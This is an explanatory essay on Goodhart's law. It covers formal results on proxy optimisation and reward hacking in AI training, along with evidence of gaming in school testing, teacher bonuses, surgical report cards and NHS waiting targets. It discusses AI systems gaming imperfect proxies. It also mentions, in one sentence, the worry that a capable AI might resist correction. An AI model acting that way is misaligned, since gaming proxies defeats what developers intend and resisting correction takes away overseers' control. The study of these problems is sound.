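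Their first theorem states that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled. Staff in the multitask model kept doing some unscored work because they found it satisfying, but the system in this model has no such reason to preserve the omitted features.

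One of their examples is an online platform whose objective gives equal weight to advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the squares of these four features can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the platform starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 units each of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that no feature can fall below zero, and that the system keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being.

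| Stage | Proxy (revenue + engagement) | Diversity + well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| All four features equal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Just before the end | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The platform's total is highest when the proxy reaches 10. It then falls, but drops below its starting value only once the proxy passes 14. The whole net loss comes from the last 0.14 points of a proxy increase of just over 10. A system that stopped at 14 would have left the platform no worse off than it began.

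Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level if, for every level, the states that reach it within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set. This means that lowering one feature indefinitely can't be offset by increases in the others within the resource limit.

Neth objects that the theorem applies only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and in practice that feature may reach its minimum before much harm is done. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any objective with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

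Neth proposes a different condition. If some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present, then fully maximising the proxy must leave things worse than they are now. This is easier to check against a real case, because one only has to judge whether the world would be worse without, say, any community well-being. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The platform does not meet it, because it could reach a total of 17.3 with no community well-being by dividing its resources equally among the other three features, but it still ends up worse off when the proxy is fully maximised.

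Leaving a feature out of a proxy sometimes does no harm. Suppose a school can divide five hours between reading and games, and an hour of reading is worth twice as much as an hour of games. If the school's grade counts only reading, it will spend all five hours on reading, which is also the best use of the time. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, identifies conditions under which a proxy that covers everything people care about can still lead to catastrophe.

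### Proxies that are always safe to raise

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), Skalse and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking as a drop in expected performance on the true objective caused by optimising an imperfect proxy. A proxy is unhackable if increasing its expected value never lowers the expected value of the objective.

This is a very demanding standard for a system that can vary its behaviour at random, as chatbots do. Suppose a model can respond in three ways, with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and objective values of 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks the three responses correctly. A model that always gives the middle response averages 1 on the proxy and 2 on the objective. A model that gives the top response 55% of the time and the bottom response otherwise has a higher proxy average, 1.1, but a lower objective average, 1.65. In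 this example, the proxy would be unhackable only if the middle response's objective value were exactly halfway between the other two, or if all three values were the same.

Since few real proxies could meet this standard, developers usually try to limit how far training can move a model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* studies proxies that people trust because they correlate with the objective. According to Kwa and colleagues, the paper found that a KL penalty on a model's individual actions can be ineffective. One possible reason is that a small change in behaviour can have large consequences. For example, a delivery robot that takes one different turning may spend the rest of the day somewhere else. Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting changes in how often the system ends up in each situation. Kwa and colleagues reply that if developers measure those changes with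 KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors cause the same problem as before.

### How much optimisation it takes

Many of these theorems describe what happens as optimisation pressure increases without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results don't establish how soon the harm begins, and neither does Neth's condition. The tail theorems can also be a poor guide to moderate pressure. In the earlier example, the exploit is never worth more than 10 points, so the error has no heavy tail, and the average objective eventually grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. But a developer who tests 200 candidates would still have done better with 25.

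Heavy tails, however, may cause trouble only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, both the objective and the error follow power laws, and the error has the heavier tail. Their rule of thumb would predict trouble when a rater selects about 1 candidate in 256, but the proxy becomes harmful only at about 1 in 4 million. Few schools, hospitals or banks face selection that strict, but AI models or their outputs might in an automated search.

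The regressional effect begins as soon as a rater chooses between two candidates, even without such extremes. It does not make the choice harmful.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate in advance the point where a higher proxy starts to mean a lower objective. That point depends on the tail of the difference between the proxy and the objective. To know the tail, a developer would need a mathematical description of the objective, which would make the proxy unnecessary. They think it plausible that strong optimisation of such systems is harmful by default, because the difference can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves open. They therefore call for limiting optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent.

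The argument is convincing about what developers can learn from theory and proxy scores alone. It is weaker about what they can learn by other means, since people can often judge whether a sample of answers is good without being able to define goodness mathematically. But if 1% of candidates have an exploit, a careful inspection of 100 candidates will miss it 37% of the time. The claim that harm is the default also relies on theorems about particular distributions, and nobody has shown that the errors of real AI systems follow those distributions.

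Neth suggests a more modest policy of optimising the proxy until the objective starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) propose a similar form of early stopping for reinforcement learning. People following this policy don't have to predict the turning point, but they do have to notice when they have passed it. Neth points out that the damage may appear only after a delay, and that the objective may fall for unrelated reasons. Maier and colleagues also worry that a sufficiently capable AI system might resist correction, so that a developer who waited for signs of harm would act too late.

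## School accountability: second tests, randomised trials and later outcomes

Education researchers can often check a grade against a second test, because American pupils take several tests in the same subjects and only some have consequences for their schools.

### How a second test works

Most tests cover only a sample of the curriculum. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has 100 topics and the state's graded test covers the same 40 every year. Teachers at two schools notice this and spend more time on those 40. A second test draws on all 100 topics, and nobody prepares for it.

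| | Tested topics known (of 40) | Other topics known (of 60) | Graded test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both schools before | 24 | 36 | 60% | 60% |
| School G after | 34 | 28 | 85% | 62% |
| School H after | 34 | 20 | 85% | 54% |

The graded score rises by 25 points at both schools. At School G, 23 of those points are inflation, but pupils know two more topics than before. At School H, pupils know six fewer topics than before. The gap between the two tests shows that both schools' grades are inflated, but only the second test's results show whether pupils know less than before.

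The design has two main weaknesses. The tests may cover different material, so real progress on a topic that the second test omits would look like inflation. Pupils may also put little effort into a test that doesn't count. This lowers the second test's scores but not their trend if effort is the same every year, but if pupils start trying harder on the graded test, its scores rise without any extra learning.

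Correlations with other measures can stay high even when every school's grade is inflated. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argue in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains made under pressure.

Daniel Koretz, an American education researcher, had used the second-test design a decade earlier with Robert Linn and other colleagues, in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991). When a large school district replaced one commercial test with another, third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year below what earlier pupils had achieved when that test still counted. Researchers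 who write fresh questions to match an old AI benchmark use the same design.

### Kentucky and Chicago

The most common second test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. Typically, about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools take it for each state, subject and grade. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and individual schools don't receive results, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

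In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test, KIRIS, with cash rewards for schools that improved and sanctions for those that declined. According to White (1997), *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, scores had risen by 1997 in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest gains in reading and mathematics.

Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether these gains represented real learning in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). They compared the gains with NAEP results, in standard deviations:

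| Subject and grade | Period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

A gain of 0.61 would move a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to about the 73rd percentile, but a gain of 0.17 would move them only to about the 57th.

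Differences in content are unlikely to explain gaps this large, because Kentucky had partly modelled its test on NAEP. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Education Week (1998) quoted a draft report in which reviewers of the Kentucky programme said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the assessment.

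Kentucky's mathematics scores on NAEP rose at roughly the national rate, and its reading scores improved later. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that fourth-graders' NAEP reading scores were significantly higher in 1998 than in 1994. Critics had suspected that the state achieved this by excluding more pupils with disabilities. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Kentucky's grade was badly inflated in the early years, but its schools may still have been getting better. NAEP scores alone can't establish whether the rewards and sanctions were responsible.

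Chicago is a better comparison because it raised the stakes of a test it already used. From 1996, the district judged each school by how many pupils scored above national norms. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who missed a lower cut-off had to attend summer school and might have to repeat the year. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state test.

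Jacob also examined answers to individual questions, which suggested that pupils had acquired skills specific to the graded test and were trying harder on it. Greater effort is an unusual kind of inflation because nobody has to neglect anything to produce it, and pupils who learn to work harder may benefit in other ways. But teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held some back before they reached a grade where the results mattered, and shifted effort away from science and social studies. The multitask model predicts this shift in effort, which could have caused degradation in science and social studies even if reading and mathematics were unharmed.

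### How general the gap is

Koretz has argued that matching tests more closely to the curriculum won't prevent score inflation. He noted in a 2008 *Education Week* commentary that some of the most serious cases came from Kentucky, whose test was based on the state's own standards. The problem has more to do with predictability than with asking about the wrong things. Even a test that asks only about important material leaves some important material out, and teachers can neglect it if they can predict what will come up. His *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) makes the same case at greater length.

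Kentucky's gap in fourth-grade mathematics was unusually large, more than four times the gap that *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found across the country. Between 2009 and 2024, state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Earlier comparisons, covering four states in the 1990s and 26 states from 2003 to 2005, found a difference of 0.08 standard deviations every two years.

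State and national trends still largely agreed. Reardon and his colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between them after allowing for measurement error, so a state whose own test shows unusually fast progress has usually progressed on NAEP as well. NAEP trends have a reliability of only 0.45, which means that chance accounts for more than half the variation in observed two-year changes. A single two-year gap is therefore weak evidence of inflation in any one state. Reardon and his colleagues found that a state trend, once adjusted for its usual bias and for noise, can sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than NAEP itself does, because state tests cover far more pupils. They do not attribute the whole average gap to gaming, since differences in content could also contribute to it.

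There is also good evidence that accountability has raised scores on a second test. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob studied the No Child Left Behind Act, which required every state to grade its schools from 2002. Some states already had similar systems, so the law changed less for them. Compared with those states, the others gained about 0.23 standard deviations in fourth-grade mathematics on NAEP by 2007, but there was no such gain in fourth-grade reading. The mathematics result is hard to explain as score inflation, because schools had little reason to prepare for NAEP.

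*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes that high stakes cause score inflation and blames lax test security, whatever the stakes. It argues that researchers who blame the stakes have left security out of their analysis. This objection is reasonable for simple comparisons between states, which may differ in both security and stakes. It is less convincing for Chicago, where scores on an existing test rose sharply after the district raised the stakes. Security and stakes can also interact, since staff may be more tempted to alter unguarded answer sheets when their jobs may depend on the results.

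### Pupils near the pass mark and altered answer sheets

Second tests can show that scores are inflated, but not what teachers did to inflate them. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a testing handbook, lists several unintended consequences of accountability, including coaching, a narrowed curriculum, cheating and "triage", in which schools concentrate on pupils who might just pass.

In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) looked for triage in Chicago after both the 1996 reform and No Child Left Behind. They compared fifth-graders who sat an exam just after it began to count with fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores but sat the same exam just before it did. If teachers had helped everyone equally, pupils at every level should have gained.

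Test scores after both reforms fit the pattern a cut-off would produce. Pupils in the middle scored significantly higher than expected, those at the bottom scored the same as expected or lower, and the evidence for the top tenth was mixed.

Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that raising standards can remove a school's incentive to help weaker pupils. Suppose a year of extra help can raise a pupil's score by at most 10 points. With a pass mark of 50, the school has an incentive to help a pupil at 45, who could then pass. If the state raises the mark to 60, a year of help is no longer enough for that pupil to pass, and the school has no incentive to offer it. A target of having every pupil pass by 2014 didn't solve this problem, because many of the weakest pupils would have left school long before then.

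The results for older pupils suggest that adding a lower cut-off may help. In 1998, sixth- and eighth-graders had to reach a much lower score to avoid summer school. Gains were still largest among pupils in the middle, but the estimated effect on the weakest pupils was never negative. The weakest pupils had their own reason to work, which was to avoid summer school, so the improvement may not have come from their teachers.

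Case studies give more direct evidence of what teachers did. Neal and Schanzenbach describe research by Jennifer Booher-Jennings at a Texas school where teachers used earlier results to sort pupils into groups, then concentrated on those who seemed able to pass. Another study found that a Chicago school had directed a new after-school programme at pupils near important cut-offs. A single school can't show how common this was, but the Chicago scores suggest it was not rare.

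Some school staff changed pupils' answers on tests. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving an identical run of answers late in the test. They estimate that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that relatively small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

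In 2002 the district used this method to choose classrooms for a closely supervised retest. Jacob and Levitt reported that reading scores in the classrooms suspected of cheating fell by more than a full school year on average. Scores barely changed in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers, so the retest also cleared some teachers whose pupils had made unusually rapid progress.

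Cheating on that scale can't explain most of the inflation in a case like Kentucky's. Even if 5% of classrooms cheated and each raised its scores by one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Jacob and Levitt's figure is a minimum, because their method misses subtle cheating. But about 44% of Kentucky's classrooms would have had to inflate their scores by one standard deviation to produce the gap in fourth-grade mathematics.

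### Two trials of teacher pay

The studies discussed so far compare years, cities or states that may have differed in other ways. Two randomised trials avoid this problem, although they tested bonuses for teachers rather than public grades. In both, researchers offered the bonuses at schools chosen by lottery and compared those schools with the ones not chosen.

Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer ran a randomised trial in rural Kenya and reported it in *Teacher Incentives* (2010). Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman ran another in Andhra Pradesh, India, and reported it in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011).

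| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools offered rewards | 50 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| What earned a reward | Being among the schools with the best or most improved exam results | Average improvement in pupils' scores, for the school or for each teacher |
| Size of reward | 21–43% of a month's pay for winners | About 3% of a year's pay on average |
| Effect on rewarded tests | About 0.14 standard deviations in the second year | 0.27 in mathematics and 0.17 in language after two years |
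| Effect on other tests | No clear gain | 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies |

In Kenya, teachers were absent as often as before, set no more homework and taught in the same way, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. Pupils did better on the exams that determined the prizes, but not on other exams, and the advantage disappeared after the programme ended. The formula penalised schools for pupils who missed the exams, so more pupils sat them, but it did not reduce the dropout rate. This is a clear case of inflation. Pupils at the prize schools did no worse than the others on the unrewarded exams, so the results are not evidence of degradation.

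In India, teachers were also absent as often as before, but they reported setting more work and holding extra classes. Pupils improved on both routine questions and questions that required them to apply a concept in an unfamiliar way. The gains in science and social studies are the most persuasive result, because the bonuses did not depend on scores in either subject.

The size of the rewards probably doesn't explain the difference, since the Kenyan prizes were worth roughly 2–4% of a year's pay, about the same as the average Indian bonus. Rewarding Kenyan teachers as a school rather than individually probably doesn't explain it either. Indian schools with group bonuses also improved, though in later years they improved less than schools with individual bonuses.

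The tests are a more plausible explanation. Kenyan teachers were preparing pupils for district exams in a familiar format. In India, an outside organisation gave and marked the tests, which included conceptual questions that were harder to drill. The payment formulas also differed. In India, almost any extra improvement above a low minimum earned more money, while a Kenyan school that expected to finish outside the winning group had little reason to try.

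The relationship between subjects may also matter. In the multitask model, rewarding one task does no harm if doing that task makes the other easier. An Indian pupil who reads better, for example, can learn more from a science textbook. Winters (2008) found some evidence of this in Florida, where science proficiency rose even though the state's school grades did not depend on science, apparently because pupils had learned more reading and mathematics. Chicago's teachers, by contrast, shifted effort away from science. Rewarding reading can therefore improve the skills pupils need for science while reducing the time they spend on it, and the net result depends on which effect is larger.

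Nobody randomised these differences between the two countries, so the trials can't establish which one was decisive. In a later paper, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2012), Muralidharan reported that pupils whose teachers had individual bonuses throughout five years of primary school were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language, and were also ahead in science and social studies. The Kenyan gains disappeared once the prizes ended, but the Indian bonuses were still in place. The Indian results therefore show that gains can accumulate over a long programme, but don't show whether they would last after it ended.

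### Texas ratings and adult earnings

Even a good second test measures only how pupils perform on a test. If accountability improves their education, it should also affect their lives after school, and researchers can look for this effect in college records and earnings.

Such benefits were unexpected in 1990s Texas, where test scores were probably inflated. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) questioned whether the state's celebrated gains were valid. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, pupils had improved substantially more on the state test than on NAEP. The same critique notes that the paper's findings conflicted with another RAND report, and that part of its analysis relied on a sample of only 20 schools that the researchers had collected for other purposes.

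David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks followed Texas high-school pupils to age 25 in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). The state rated schools as Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, mainly by the share of pupils who passed the state test. Poorer pupils and each large ethnic group had to meet the standard separately, so a school couldn't offset a low pass rate in one group with a high one in another. The pass rate required to avoid the bottom rating rose five percentage points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000.

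These increases put some schools at risk of a low rating in certain years but not others. Deming and colleagues used pupils' earlier scores to predict each school's risk, then compared year groups at the same school. This removes the effect of lasting differences between schools, such as neighbourhood wealth.

Pupils at schools in danger of a Low-Performing rating did better on the state's tenth-grade mathematics test. They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned about 1% more at age 25. That gain is modest, but teachers can't produce it by drilling pupils on the format of a test, so these pupils gained something of lasting value even if the pressure also inflated their scores.

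Schools close to the threshold for a Recognized rating faced the same test and the same kind of formula, but the pressure did not benefit their pupils overall. Pupils who had arrived with low scores were considerably less likely to complete college and earned less as adults. These schools classified more of their low-scoring pupils as eligible for special education, which removed them from the rating calculation.

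Deming and colleagues attribute the difference to the options each group of schools had. A school in danger of the bottom rating had too many weak pupils to exclude, so it had to teach them. A school hoping to be Recognized already had a high pass rate, and removing a few weak pupils could be enough. Suppose 78 of 100 pupils pass and the school needs 80%. Excluding three who would fail raises the pass rate to 78 out of 97, or 80.4%, without anyone learning anything. A school where 40 of 100 pass and the target is 45% would have to exclude 12 pupils, which would be much harder to justify.

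This is the clearest case of one grading system helping some pupils and harming others. An evaluation that averaged over all schools could have missed both effects. The study's main limitation is that schools near the two thresholds differed in more than their ratings, so raising the bottom threshold would not necessarily extend its benefits to better schools. The comparison also does not show whether Texas pupils as a whole would have been better off without ratings. The loophole is easier to address, because a state can include pupils in special education in the ratings or check whether their numbers rise in schools near a threshold.

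### Inspection grades in England

Inspectors can notice things that a formula misses, including teachers who drill for a test. England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, sends inspectors at short notice to watch lessons, talk to staff and pupils and examine a school's work. Until 2024 they gave each state school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. If they judged a local-authority school inadequate, the government usually transferred it to an academy trust, which runs state-funded schools outside local-authority control.

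These grades predicted little about how an individual pupil would do. In *School quality ratings are weak predictors of students' achievement and well-being* (2021), Sophie von Stumm and colleagues followed 4,391 pupils. The rating of a pupil's secondary school accounted for about 4% of the variation in exam results at 16, and about 1% after allowing for family background and results at 11. It also predicted well-being only weakly. John Jerrim, Sam Sims and Christian Bokhove also pointed out that parents choose a secondary school using a judgement that may already be years old, then send a child there for five more years.

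However, 1% matters more than it sounds. Most of the variation in exam results is between pupils at the same school, which even a perfect school rating could not predict. If half of pupils attended better-rated schools and the rating explained 1% of the variation, the two groups' average results would differ by 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the Kenyan bonuses on the rewarded exams. The grades could therefore still contain some information about schools, even though they were a poor guide to one child's prospects.

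Inspections also seem to have improved the schools that did worst. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (2015), Iftikhar Hussain compared primary schools that failed an inspection early in the school year with schools that failed after that year's tests. Both groups were weak enough to fail, but only the first had time to respond before the tests. Pupils in the first group scored higher, and the benefit persisted after they moved to secondary school. Hussain found no evidence that gaming explained the gains. Rebecca Allen and Simon Burgess (2012) likewise found that secondary schools that narrowly failed an inspection later improved their exam results more than those that narrowly passed.

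Critics objected to the single-phrase overall grade partly because of its effect on staff. Ruth Perry, a primary head teacher, took her own life in January 2023 after inspectors told her that they would lower her school's grade from outstanding to inadequate. They judged the quality of education good, but rated the school inadequate overall because of weaknesses in safeguarding, its procedures for protecting children. A coroner concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death.

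In September 2024 the government ended single-phrase judgements for state schools, arguing that they gave parents little information and put too much pressure on schools. For a transitional year, Ofsted kept separate grades for areas such as leadership and the quality of education. In November 2025 it introduced report cards, with grades for several areas, including achievement, inclusion, and attendance and behaviour, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". It judges safeguarding separately, as either met or not met.

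A report card gives parents more detail and makes it less likely that one problem will hide everything else about a school. It also creates more cut-offs for schools to worry about. Sinéad Mc Brearty, who assessed the plans' likely effect on staff well-being for Ofsted in 2025, concluded that the new system would not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result. It will take longer to find out whether the new grades predict pupils' outcomes better, because a child who started secondary school when the report cards arrived won't sit final exams there until about 2030.

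## Hospitals, nursing homes and universities: ratings checked against independent records

Hospitals, nursing homes and universities supply many of the figures behind their own ratings, whereas somebody else usually marks pupils' tests. This makes gaming easier, because they can raise a rating by changing a number instead of changing their work. Banks that estimate their own risk and AI developers that report on their own safety practices have the same opportunity. Researchers can check such figures against insurance claims, payrolls and other records that the rated organization doesn't control.

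Accurate figures can also mislead if the rated party chooses who is counted. A surgeon's death rate depends partly on skill and partly on which patients the surgeon agrees to treat.

### Heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures that November. The proxy was the death rate among patients who had the operation, statistically corrected for how ill they were beforehand (*risk adjustment*). The objective was better health for everyone with serious heart disease, including people whom surgeons turn away.

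New York's risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to an early study cited by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Some of this fall may have come from record-keeping. Hospitals themselves reported the patients' other illnesses used in the adjustment, and Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that reported rates of several of these had risen sharply. Recording more illness raises a hospital's expected death rate, so the same number of deaths looks better. British hospitals may have done something similar. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* describes a drastic increase between 2006 and 2013 in the share of deaths that they recorded under palliative care, which could raise their expected number of deaths.

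Hospitals can lower their death rate for surgery by choosing which patients to operate on, without falsifying any records. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 heart patients are at low risk, and that 2% of them die whether or not they have surgery. The other 200 are at high risk, and 10% of them die with surgery but 20% die without it.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients who have surgery | 500 | 650 |
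| High-risk patients who have surgery | 200 | 50 |
| Deaths among surgical patients | 30 of 700 (4.3%) | 18 of 700 (2.6%) |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 36 | 51 |

The published death rate falls by more than a third even though 15 more people die. Risk adjustment would reveal this only if the state's records included whatever put the 200 patients at high risk.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern among all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can decline a patient, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers used 1987–1994 claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They used the cost of each patient's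 hospital care in the previous year as a measure of how ill the patient was.

Between 1990 and 1994 this cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and barely changed among those in other states. Among heart-attack patients it rose by 8–9% in both groups of states. Heart patients in general had not become healthier, so surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had shifted towards operating on healthier patients.

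Surgery became more common only among the healthier heart-attack patients, who gained little from it. Patients who had been in hospital during the previous year fared worse. Fewer of them had angioplasty, which opens an artery with a balloon, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 9.4%. Their death rate rose significantly in one of the two main versions of the analysis. But the death rate among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point, so the report cards would have looked successful in a study of only those patients.

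This is good evidence of degradation, at least in the short run. Sicker patients' outcomes also worsened in a comparison limited to three neighbouring states, although the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues warn that they observed at most the first four years of each programme and that the long-run benefits could be large.

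### Why other studies disagree

An earlier Medicare study had reached a much more favourable conclusion. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. These rates were not adjusted for risk, so hospitals could not have lowered them by recording more illnesses. The study also found that New York's surgical patients were becoming riskier and that fewer residents were leaving the state for the operation. Its data end in 1992, when the reports had only just begun to name surgeons, so it may have missed some of the later selection of patients.

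Part of New York's improvement would probably have happened anyway. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) cites research showing that the death rate in Massachusetts, which had no report cards, fell at a similar pace between 1990 and 1992.

Their own study avoids comparisons between states by tracking individual New York hospitals after the state identified them as having unusually high death rates. In the following year these hospitals lost about five bypass patients a month, roughly 10% of the average hospital's volume, and all the loss was among lower-risk patients. Their risk-adjusted mortality, which had averaged 3.8%, fell by 1.2 percentage points.

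Some of this fall could be luck, because a hospital with unusually bad results usually improves later even if it changes nothing. But luck should also have made the hospitals with unusually low death rates look worse afterwards, and their mortality rose by only 0.2–0.3 points. Real improvement is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the fall. Cutler and colleagues found no reduction in high-risk patients at the hospitals with poor results, but hospitals across the state could still have avoided such patients, whether or not the state had singled them out.

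Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, dispute that report cards led providers in Pennsylvania to select healthier patients. In the early 1990s, hospitals there had a reason to prepare for the report cards, but patients could not yet read them. Better surgery and healthier patients would both have lowered the death rate during this period, but the report cards lowered it by only 0.05 percentage points. They conclude that neither occurred. However, surgeons may have become more cautious once their results were public, which was largely after the period studied.

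Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. But surgeons can also respond by trying to operate better. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded four times as strongly to learning about their own performance as to the profit at stake. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that New York surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report.

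Published outcomes for bowel-cancer surgeons in England seem to have remained reliable as a grade. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues examined the records of 111,431 patients in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (2018). According to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018), the researchers found no evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients or manipulated data, and deaths after planned operations fell substantially. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine notes that the study compared results before and after public reporting began, so it can't establish that the reporting caused the fall.

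Raters can reduce the incentive to turn patients away by leaving out of the ratings those whom surgeons are most tempted to refuse. Heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, often die even with good treatment. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* notes that these patients are less likely to have their arteries opened in states with public reporting. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less reluctant to treat them where the published figures excluded them.

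### Waiting-time targets in England

From 2001 the English National Health Service (NHS) gave hospitals star ratings that depended heavily on meeting waiting-time targets. Managers of hospitals with no stars risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) described this system as targets combined with "an element of terror" and argued that its designers had assumed gaming didn't matter.

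The article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* explains why a hospital that reports meeting a target may not have improved. The hospital may have neglected care that no target covers, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsified the figures.

Other records revealed examples of all three:

- In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine NHS trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.
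- Family doctors had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. By 2005 many had stopped taking bookings more than two or three days ahead, which met the target but made it harder for patients to plan a visit.
- Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that at least 25 patients had lost vision as a result.

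Hospitals reported in 2004–05 that about 96% of patients left emergency departments within four hours, but only about three-quarters of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or count time in a queue before staff registered them, so the gap is not a direct measure of false reporting.

The Bristol case is clear evidence of harm to particular patients, but it doesn't show whether targets harmed patients overall. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but not the same target regime. They found that targets reduced waiting times without diverting effort from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health at discharge. Extra money might also have explained England's improvement, so they compared hospitals within England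 and found that those under greater pressure to improve had responded more strongly. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England with Wales, where hospitals faced much weaker consequences for missing targets, and also found that England reduced its long waits more.

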